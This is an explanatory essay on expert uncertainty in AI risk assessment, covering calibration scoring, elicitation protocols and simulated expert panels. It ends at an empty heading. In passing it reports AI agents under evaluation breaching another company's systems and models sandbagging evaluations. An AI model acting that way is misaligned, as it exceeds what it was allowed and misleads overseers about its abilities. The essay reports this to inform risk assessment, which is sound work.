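# Should uncertainty in expert AI risk judgments raise the required level of scrutiny?

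## What does it mean for a risk judgment to be uncertain, and what would more scrutiny mean?

AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers assess new models before releasing them, and the results affect whether they release a model, who may use it and how tightly they guard it against theft. Most of these assessments depend at some point on expert judgment, and experts are often unsure of their answers. An assessor may put the chance of a serious accident at 1% but say the true figure could be nine times higher.

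A rule could respond to that second remark by requiring a deeper review or stronger protections when the assessor is unsure. Or it could base the requirement on the 1% alone and record the doubt alongside it.

### Why so much rests on experts

Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. Where accidents are common, past records supply much of the evidence for both. Advanced AI has few such records, and it also lacks the usual substitute, a design that engineers can reason from. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit billions or trillions of adjustable variables to data instead of assembling a model from parts that someone designed and understands, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how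 the system will behave.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. It did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. That seems the right way to read a single incident, which proves that such things can happen but is a poor basis for estimating how often they will.

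Records also become outdated quickly, so an estimate that was sound for last year's model may not hold for this year's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

Tests meant to fill the gap are hard to interpret, and they can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite error at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled safety-relevant decisions in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests.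 Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its score if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was false. A model may therefore score badly because it guessed wrong about the test's purpose.

Even a perfect test of a model would not show how much harm it will cause. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that analysts may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks and still have no idea how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. Any estimate of that has to rely on judgment. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, as the UN panel warns in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.

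### Chance and ignorance

A risk judgment can be uncertain in two different ways, and an example from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) helps separate them. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. In the example, an observer has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. How strongly should the observer expect a star on the next roll?

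Lohn considers a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. He gives three answers to how likely the die is to land on a star, because the question can be read in three ways. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favor, which is 1/6 because only one of the six faces is known to have a star. *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, which is 4/6 because two faces are known to be blank. A *probability* estimate is a guess at how often stars would come up, and 1/3 is a reasonable guess because one of the three visible faces has a star.

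The evidence can be split into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The probability is C/(C + N), or 1/6 divided by 3/6, which gives 1/3. This formula leaves out ignorance, so using it amounts to assuming that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. An observer who instead gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would arrive at 5/12. Both answers are consistent with the evidence, but the number 1/3 alone doesn't show that the evidence leaves the probability unsettled.

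Now take a second die with all six faces in view, two of them starred. Belief, plausibility and probability are all 1/3. On the simple estimate the two dice are equally likely to show a star, but the observer could learn more only by inspecting the first. Turning over its hidden faces would replace the range of 1/6 to 4/6 with a single probability, which could be anywhere in that range. No amount of inspection would reveal which face of either die will land on top.

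Risk analysts call the randomness of the roll *aleatoric* uncertainty and the ignorance about the faces *epistemic* uncertainty. *Aleatoric* comes from the Latin for dice and *epistemic* from the Greek for knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. More knowledge can reduce or even eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but some randomness always remains. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats this point as crucial for interpreting any risk assessment.

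The line between the two is less firm than the die suggests. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that analysts choose where to draw it. A gambler treats the roll as chance, whereas a physicist with a high-speed camera might treat part of it as something to find out. The paper also adds a third category, *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analyst has the right variables and categories. For example, the die might have more than six faces. In AI, the equivalent is a kind of harm that nobody thought to list, and an expert who has overlooked it can give a narrow range that is badly wrong.

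Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Ordinary cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, so much of the uncertainty about them can fairly be described as chance. In a study that Lohn cites, AI models advocated tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. That figure describes the simulations rather precisely, but experts still don't know how real crises would unfold or how far human leaders would defer to an AI system's advice, and the danger depends on both.

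Belief and plausibility also have problems. Lohn concedes that different methods of combining several experts' answers can give different results, sometimes paradoxical ones, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. Experts asked for a belief must still put a number on something close to unknowable. The two terms are most useful for separating questions that a single probability combines, which is Lohn's main argument for them.

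### Risk level and confidence, scrutiny and safeguards

The *risk level* is the best estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Confidence* is how well the evidence supports that estimate. Experts often express confidence as a range. An expert who puts the probability of a harm at "1%, and almost certainly between 0.8% and 1.2%" is much more confident than one who says "1%, but it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9%." Confidence can vary independently of the risk level, so high confidence doesn't imply low risk. An expert can be very sure that a system is dangerous, or have only weak grounds for thinking it safe.

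A wide range does not necessarily mean that an expert knows little, because chance can widen it too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The same answer, 20 points on each level, could come from an expert who understands a hazard thoroughly and knows its outcomes are erratic, or from one who knows almost nothing about it. For this reason, Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

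*Scrutiny* is work people do to learn more about a system before they decide, such as further tests, an outside review or a fuller assessment. *Safeguards* reduce the harm itself, for example by limiting who has access to the system or securing it against theft. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing audits, model evaluations and red-teaming (in which a team plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses) under risk analysis, and access controls under mitigation.

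Scrutiny and safeguards are easy to confuse because people call both "caution." Scrutiny doesn't make a system safer by itself. Its value depends on what people do with the findings, which can raise the risk estimate as well as lower it. A safeguard works even if no one learns anything from it. Some measures do both. Bengio and colleagues class continuous monitoring as mitigation because it lets a developer catch and stop misuse, but it also produces evidence about how people use the system. A rule still has to specify whether it requires scrutiny or safeguards, because a developer could run ten more tests without protecting anyone.

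### Two designs for a rule

Most AI risk rules set a *threshold*, a level of risk or capability at which the developer must do more. The two designs differ in what can cause a system to cross it.

- **Separate design.** If the best estimate reaches the threshold, the requirement applies. If it falls short, the requirement does not apply, however unsure the experts are. They report their confidence beside the estimate.
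- **Linked design.** Low confidence raises the required scrutiny or safeguards, even if the best estimate stays where it was.

Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of serious harm, and the experts' best estimate is 4%. Under the separate design, the system stays below the threshold whether their range runs from 3.9% to 4.1% or from 1% to 12%. Under a linked design, the wide range has consequences that depend on which of two forms the rule takes.

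In the *investigation form*, low confidence means the developer must run further tests or commission an outside review, and then the experts estimate the risk again. If the new range is well below 5%, no further investigation is required. The extra burden is temporary, at least when tests can reduce the uncertainty.

In the *stricter-tier form*, low confidence moves the system into a higher risk category, and the safeguards of that category apply at once. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *Risk Tiers*. Their tiers are categories of expected harm, each with measures fixed in advance, and a "safety buffer" at the boundaries keeps borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier. The buffer grows with the possible measurement error. With a buffer of half a percentage point, the 4% system above would stay in the lower tier. With a buffer of two points it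 would move up, even though the estimate is still 4%. Caputo and colleagues also want larger buffers in higher tiers, and a heavier burden of proof on anyone who wants to shrink them. In this form, the extra safeguards last as long as the uncertainty does, which could be the life of the product if no available test can narrow the range.

A rule can combine these forms of scrutiny by requiring safeguards now and lifting them if an investigation turns out well. Each form still needs its own argument, because a good reason to investigate a poorly understood system more closely is not necessarily a reason to restrict it.

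Under the separate design, experts can still report their doubts. A developer could, for example, state its confidence as a separate item in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not covertly pursue aims of their own, recommends that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest. A regulator could record the answer beside the risk estimate or use it to trigger more scrutiny, so the recommendation is compatible with either design. A reported number can still influence a decision when the written rule gives it no role. Lohn expects that the high ignorance around AI may produce alarmingly large plausibility figures, and that these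 may prompt more aggressive policy.

### Systems A and B

A simple example with two hypothetical systems illustrates the disagreement. An accident with either system costs 100 units, and safeguards that remove the risk completely cost 2 units. System A has a known accident rate of 1%. System B's rate is unknown, with a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. B's average rate is therefore also 1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1%).

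The comparison works only if "best estimate" means this average. An expert who gave B's single most likely rate would say 0.1%, and a rule that used that figure would rank B as ten times safer than A. With the average, the two systems have the same risk level and differ only in confidence. A is like the die with every face in view, since an accident is still a matter of chance but there is nothing left to learn about the odds. B is like a die with hidden faces, so more could be learned about its odds.

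Under the separate design, A and B face identical requirements, and B's file contains a note about the wide range. Under the investigation form of the linked design, someone must try to find out which kind of system B is before B goes ahead. Under the stricter-tier form, B gets the safeguards, at a cost of 2 units, while A may go without them.

The experts in this example can state odds of 90 to 10, whereas an expert on a new AI system may be unable to give any odds. The example also leaves out what an investigation would cost and how reliably it would tell a 0.1% system from a 9.1% one. But it isolates the point in dispute, which is whether B deserves more scrutiny than A when their average danger is the same but B has a one-in-ten chance of being about nine times as dangerous.

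## How well do experts know what they do not know?

In the example of Systems A and B, the experts knew how unsure to be about B, but real experts may not. A linked design attaches consequences to the width of an expert's range, so it works only if wider ranges tend to go with larger errors. Researchers have checked this in many fields by comparing experts' ranges with the true values. They call the match between stated confidence and results *calibration*. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true value.

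### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgments, along with their ranges and reasons. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed one widely used version, the *classical model*, in 1988. Scientists have since applied it to volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

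In the method Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer two sets of questions. The *target questions* are the ones the study is meant to answer. The *seed questions* are questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, for example, one seed question asked how many pounds of fish commercial boats landed in 2006, a figure the government had not yet released. General-knowledge questions don't work as seeds, because scores on them don't predict how well experts do in their own field.

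For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The 50th is the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and the other two enclose a 90% range. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across many questions.

A *statistical accuracy score* tests how well experts judge their own uncertainty. The simplest version counts misses, where the true value falls outside an expert's 90% range. With ten seed questions, an expert should expect one miss. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01 and five or more with probability 0.002.

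The full score uses all four bins, and Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let N be the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ the share that should have. Then

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The accuracy score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

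Accuracy alone is not enough. On ten questions, an expert with absurdly wide ranges and well-placed medians would have no misses and still score 0.55. The model therefore adds an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges:

I = the average over all seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the plausible range in bin k. The plausible range covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, plus 10% at each end. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the weighted combination of experts the best score on the seed questions.

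Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, answer ten seed questions whose answers could plausibly lie between 0 and 100. For every question, Ann gives a median of 40 and a range of 20 to 60. Ben gives the same median but a range half as wide, from 30 to 50.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | C | I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
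| Ann | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 96% |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 4% |

Ben's information score is twice Ann's, but his accuracy score is about fifty times lower, so he gets almost no weight. With a cut-off of 0.05 he would get none. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a real panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

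In the Great Lakes study, nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and two of the nine received all the weight. On the target questions, the expert with the worst accuracy score gave the most concentrated estimates and the expert with the best score gave the least concentrated, so a narrow range was a misleading sign of knowledge in that panel.

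### How often experts pass

Most experts fail the accuracy test. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, and only 87 of 320 experts passed by scoring above 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 5% would have scored below that level by chance, but 73% did, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 panels with 530 experts, and about three-quarters failed. However, about four in five of the original 33 panels included at least one expert who passed.

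Calleo argues that the test is too harsh because it assumes the seed questions are independent. One panel on political violence estimated the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge could push all eight true values above an expert's ranges, and the test would count the surge as eight independent misses. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%.

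Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published panels. On the standard test, 75% failed. The share fell to 61% when ten questions were counted as about seven independent ones, and to 52.5% when they were counted as five. In three panels where Calleo could estimate the dependence between questions from the data, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to roughly 11 to 13 independent ones. The 75% figure is therefore probably too high, but more than half of the experts fail even with the larger correction.

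The failure rate doesn't measure overconfidence directly, because an expert can also fail by setting medians consistently too high or too low. The share of ranges that contain the true value is a more direct measure. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues (2008) found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* that experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

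Regular feedback doesn't eliminate experts' overconfidence. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but were right only 23% of the time.

Soll and colleagues suggest that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to reflect this in the probabilities they state, so they don't spread them widely enough. This matters for a linked design because the uncertainty they leave out is epistemic, the kind that more scrutiny could reduce.

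### Does it help to weight experts by their record?

If good calibration is a lasting trait, an institution could use seed questions to learn whose ranges to trust. The usual test compares a performance-weighted combination of experts with a plain average of their probability distributions. On the seed questions, weighting had the higher combined score (C × I) in 31 of the 33 panels, but those same questions set the weights. In an earlier comparison, weighting beat the plain average in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison scored both methods with the same formula that set the weights, which may have favored weighting.

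A fairer test sets the weights using some seed questions and scores the result on the rest. Early results were mixed. Robert Clemen found that weighting performed better in 9 of 14 panels, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 panels, but none when they enlarged the set to 40. These researchers held back one question at a time, a method that Colson and Cooke (2017) argue is biased against weighting in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

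They illustrate the bias with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. Both fit the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast for heads then rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tail held back. Holding back a head causes the same problem in reverse.

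Colson and Cooke instead held back every possible fifth of the questions in turn. Weighted combinations beat plain averages in 26 of the 33 panels, and Cooke and colleagues found that they did so in 42 of 49 panels in the larger collection. The weighted combinations did better because their ranges were narrower, and their calibration did not improve. On the held-back questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, against 0.54 for the plain averages. Perfect calibration would give about 0.5.

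A plain average of the experts' distributions keeps their disagreements in the final range, which makes up for much of each expert's overconfidence. In the 33 panels, the lowest accuracy score for the average was 0.04, while a third of the individual experts scored below 0.0001. For a rule that depends on confidence, a group's combined distribution is therefore a much safer input than a single expert's range.

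The, method of combining experts' ranges matters, though. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their distributions gives a result that spans 0 to 11, but averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that overlaps neither expert's. In 18 of the 33 panels, combinations made by averaging percentiles failed the accuracy test. Such combinations can still improve on a typical individual. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* tested several simple ways of combining ranges, including averaging, and all of them reduced miscalibration to some degree.

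The case for performance weights has other weaknesses. Holding back a fifth of ten seed questions leaves only two to score. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts' weights swung between zero and one depending on which questions the analysts held back. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. All of these tests also use seed questions rather than the target questions. Analysts later learned the answers to target questions in only two of the 45 studies in the original database, and in none of the 33 panels.

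Cooke also co-wrote much of the favorable evidence. Calleo's simulations provide a separate check, using artificial experts and a different performance measure. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, but the usual version, with an optimized cut-off, reduced it little or not at all.

Researchers also disagree about whether experts differ enough for seed questions to be worthwhile. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found less variation between experts than between questions or from chance, and concluded that screening experts with seed questions may achieve little. Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ only by luck. For each panel, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy score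 was above the 95th percentile of the reshuffled panels in 20 of 49 cases, compared with the two or three expected by luck.

Both findings can be right. The shuffling test shows real differences between experts across many panels, but ten questions may be too few to tell reliably which members of a given panel are better. Seed questions seem more useful for identifying badly miscalibrated experts than for ranking roughly competent ones.

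### The IDEA protocol

The classical model scores experts' answers, whereas the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to improve them. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* lists the steps. Organizers recruit a diverse group, and each expert investigates the problem alone and submits a private, anonymous estimate. After feedback on these first estimates, the experts discuss the problem with a facilitator. Each then submits a second anonymous estimate, and analysts combine the results mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus.

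For each quantity, experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest value it could realistically have?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The more common three-question format fixes the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for an 80% range. In the four-step version, experts choose their own range and then state how confident they are that it contains the true value. Analysts can then convert the ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 30, a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, a proportional adjustment to 80% widens the range to about 7 to 33.

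The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the results of a test of this format, in which 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The average overconfidence was therefore 11.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 20.3. The researchers called this a substantial decrease from previous studies. That is encouraging, but a comparison with earlier studies is weaker evidence than randomly assigning experts to the two formats, because the experts and questions may differ between studies.

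*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers than when producing a range. The format could plausibly help for this reason, because in the fourth question the expert judges whether the truth is inside or outside a given range, which resembles choosing between two answers.

The evidence for the discussion stage comes mainly from forecasts of geopolitical events, and it concerns accuracy more than the width of ranges. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that the protocol performed well on these forecasts. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion caused only a modest loss of independence, and gains in group accuracy made up for it. This addresses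 a common worry that experts will copy one another, which would remove the benefit of asking several people. Hemming has also shown how to combine the two approaches by adding Cooke's performance weights to the four-step format.

### Two ways a range can fail

Experts' ranges can be too narrow on average, which a correction can fix. A correction can't help, though, if wide ranges are no more likely than narrow ones to go with bad estimates.

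Ranges that are too narrow are, in principle, simple to correct. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) supposes that a person's 50% ranges contain the truth only 33% of the time. On a bell curve, the middle 33% extends 0.43 standard deviations to either side of the center, and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so multiplying the width of every range by 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, would correct them. For 90% ranges that contain the truth half the time, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2.4, which fits Soll and Klayman's finding that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

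The arithmetic assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and experts' errors often don't. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined about 10,000 forecasts from 40 panels and found that the percentage errors had very fat tails. Extreme errors kept appearing often enough that the average never stabilized. Widening the ranges may bring coverage close to 90% and still badly understate how far off the worst estimates could be, which is a serious limitation when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

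Widening the ranges can't repair the second failure. Suppose an expert answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with typical errors (one standard deviation) of 1 unit on the easy ones and 5 on the hard ones, but gives every range the same width. If an analyst widens every range to plus or minus 6.4 units, the ranges contain 90% of the true answers overall, but nearly 100% for the easy questions and only 80% for the hard ones. The expert looks perfectly calibrated on average, but the analyst can't tell from the widths which answers to distrust. A linked design needs that information because it has to pick out the systems that experts understand least.

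The data suggest that systematic overconfidence is more common than erratic confidence, but both occur. Soll and Klayman found that erratic widths contributed to overconfidence, but the main cause was that ranges were systematically too narrow. The economic forecasts also support this, because forecasters' confidence was exaggerated but still informative. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time, compared with 23% overall.

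How informative forecasters' stated uncertainty is depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth and inflation with their errors from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so the ranges were too narrow by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2. For shorter forecasts, the ranges were, if anything, too wide. The long-range estimates are imprecise, and those for inflation are statistically compatible with good calibration. Still, widening every range by a factor fitted to the long-range forecasts would make the short-range ones worse.

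A companion post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), addresses the second failure by testing whether forecasters' errors grow when their stated uncertainty does. They did for forecasts less than a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Del Negro, the economist who wrote both posts, concludes that forecasters have a good grasp of how uncertain the present is but can't really predict how uncertain the future will be.

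The width of a range also depends heavily on who gives it. In the same survey, stated uncertainty differed much more between forecasters than its average changed over four decades. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013), in *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found stable individual differences in overconfidence among both students and finance professionals. In Cooke's 40 panels, whether a 90% range missed the true value depended more on the expert than on the question. A wide range may therefore reflect a cautious expert rather than a poorly understood problem. Comparing one expert's ranges for two systems is safer than comparing ranges from two experts, unless seed questions have shown how each expert tends to err.

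Correcting each expert separately would help but would not remove every difference. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyzed roughly five thousand 90% ranges and found that overconfidence varied significantly between questions and studies, as well as between experts, so a correction estimated on one set of questions may not suit another.

Agreement among experts cannot replace a test of their calibration. Cooke found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be more accurate than others in well-calibrated panels, but less accurate in poorly calibrated ones. Without seed questions, an outsider can't tell which kind of panel it is.

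## What do elicitation studies of AI risk show about experts' uncertainty?

Experts on AI risk can rarely check their estimates against outcomes, and many never state a range at all. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that work on catastrophic AI risk usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or alternative scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities. A few studies have asked experts for numbers. Because most of the true values are unknown, researchers have assessed those numbers using colleagues' answers, related questions with known answers, and the few forecasts that have come due.

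### Nine experts on ransomware

The most detailed set of ranges comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wanted to know how much AI would add to the damage from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They calculated yearly damage as a product of four factors:

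number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers measured AI ability with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor, experts imagined that criminals had an AI model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimated the factor's value. The chance of success covers several steps of an attack, so there were ten factors, and with five levels of difficulty each expert had about 50 estimates to make. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts answered in two rounds with an online workshop in between.

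Nobody knows the true values, so the researchers instead calculated, for each expert, how strongly the width of the expert's range correlated across estimates with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as the expert's best guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

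The test is based on the idea that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has reason to doubt their own view and should give a wider range. The expert at 0.8 did this, while the expert at 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with colleagues as when agreeing with them.

The score measures coherence with the group rather than accuracy. Suppose the group's average is 30 attackers and the true number is 80. An expert who answers 78, with a range of 70 to 86, would look overconfident, while one who answers 31, with a range of 28 to 34, would look fine. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts could be far from the truth. The scores may also overstate experts' insight into their own errors. A factor measured in thousands of dollars produces both wider ranges and larger distances from the group's average than a probability does, so pooling the factors in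 their raw units would raise the correlation between range and distance even if the experts had no such insight.

The experts were less sure about AI capabilities that nobody had yet seen, as they should have been, which is more encouraging for a linked design. As the imagined AI became more capable, the distribution of total risk implied by their answers developed a heavier tail, meaning that extreme outcomes made up more of it. The experts also disagreed more about attacker numbers and damage as the tasks got harder, though not about probabilities, which cannot rise above 1. But some experts had lapses. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

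### Simulated experts

Murray and colleagues modeled nine attack scenarios, which required thousands of estimates. They used human experts for the ransomware scenario and simulated experts for the other eight, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

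The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of attacker numbers and damage were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also varied less from one another and applied uncertainty less consistently. The tails of their distributions did not grow steadily with AI capability.

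In some scenarios, the narrow ranges also lowered the estimated risk. The models implied that expected damage would *fall* when attackers gained access to current AI, partly because the simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers. But the simulated experts had also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average. For example, if an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, the average cost is $5.9 million. An overconfident expert who ignores the unlikely case and answers "about $1 million" cuts the risk estimate by 83%.

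This is a problem for the separate design, which assumes that a rule can use an expert's best estimate without considering the expert's confidence. If the best estimate is an average, as it must be to compare Systems A and B, an expert who gives too little probability to the high end of the range also lowers the risk level. Overconfidence can then put a system below the threshold even if no one decided that confidence should affect the result.

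Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more directly, on questions with known answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's numbers and reasons, and then answer again. Lorenz and Fritz used language models for every role, including the mediator who writes the summary.

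The study could not check estimates of future ransomware damage, so it instead tested five simulated experts on the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. It hid one result at a time and asked the experts to estimate it from the rest. When the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, simulated the experts, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' results.

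The ranges were much worse, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. A panel like this could supply a reasonable best estimate but little indication of how heavily a rule should rely on it.

Estimating a hidden result from neighboring results is also easier than estimating the risk from a new model. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the panel's largest error was for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Of these tests, that case is the closest to judging a more capable system before release.

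Agreement within a simulated panel can also be misleading. Different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question before reading the mediator's summary and by 0.5 after. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider first-round spread and disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

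In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the SaferAI ransomware study, early disagreement among the simulated experts was a sign of a badly worded question, and a second round of answers nearly erased that disagreement. The experts' worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The question could refer to the $550,000 or to the average over all successful attacks, which is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts used the larger figure, but four of the five experts in each simulated panel started from the smaller one. After reading the summary, the one Claude expert who had interpreted the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert in both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

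### 100 points across five levels of harm

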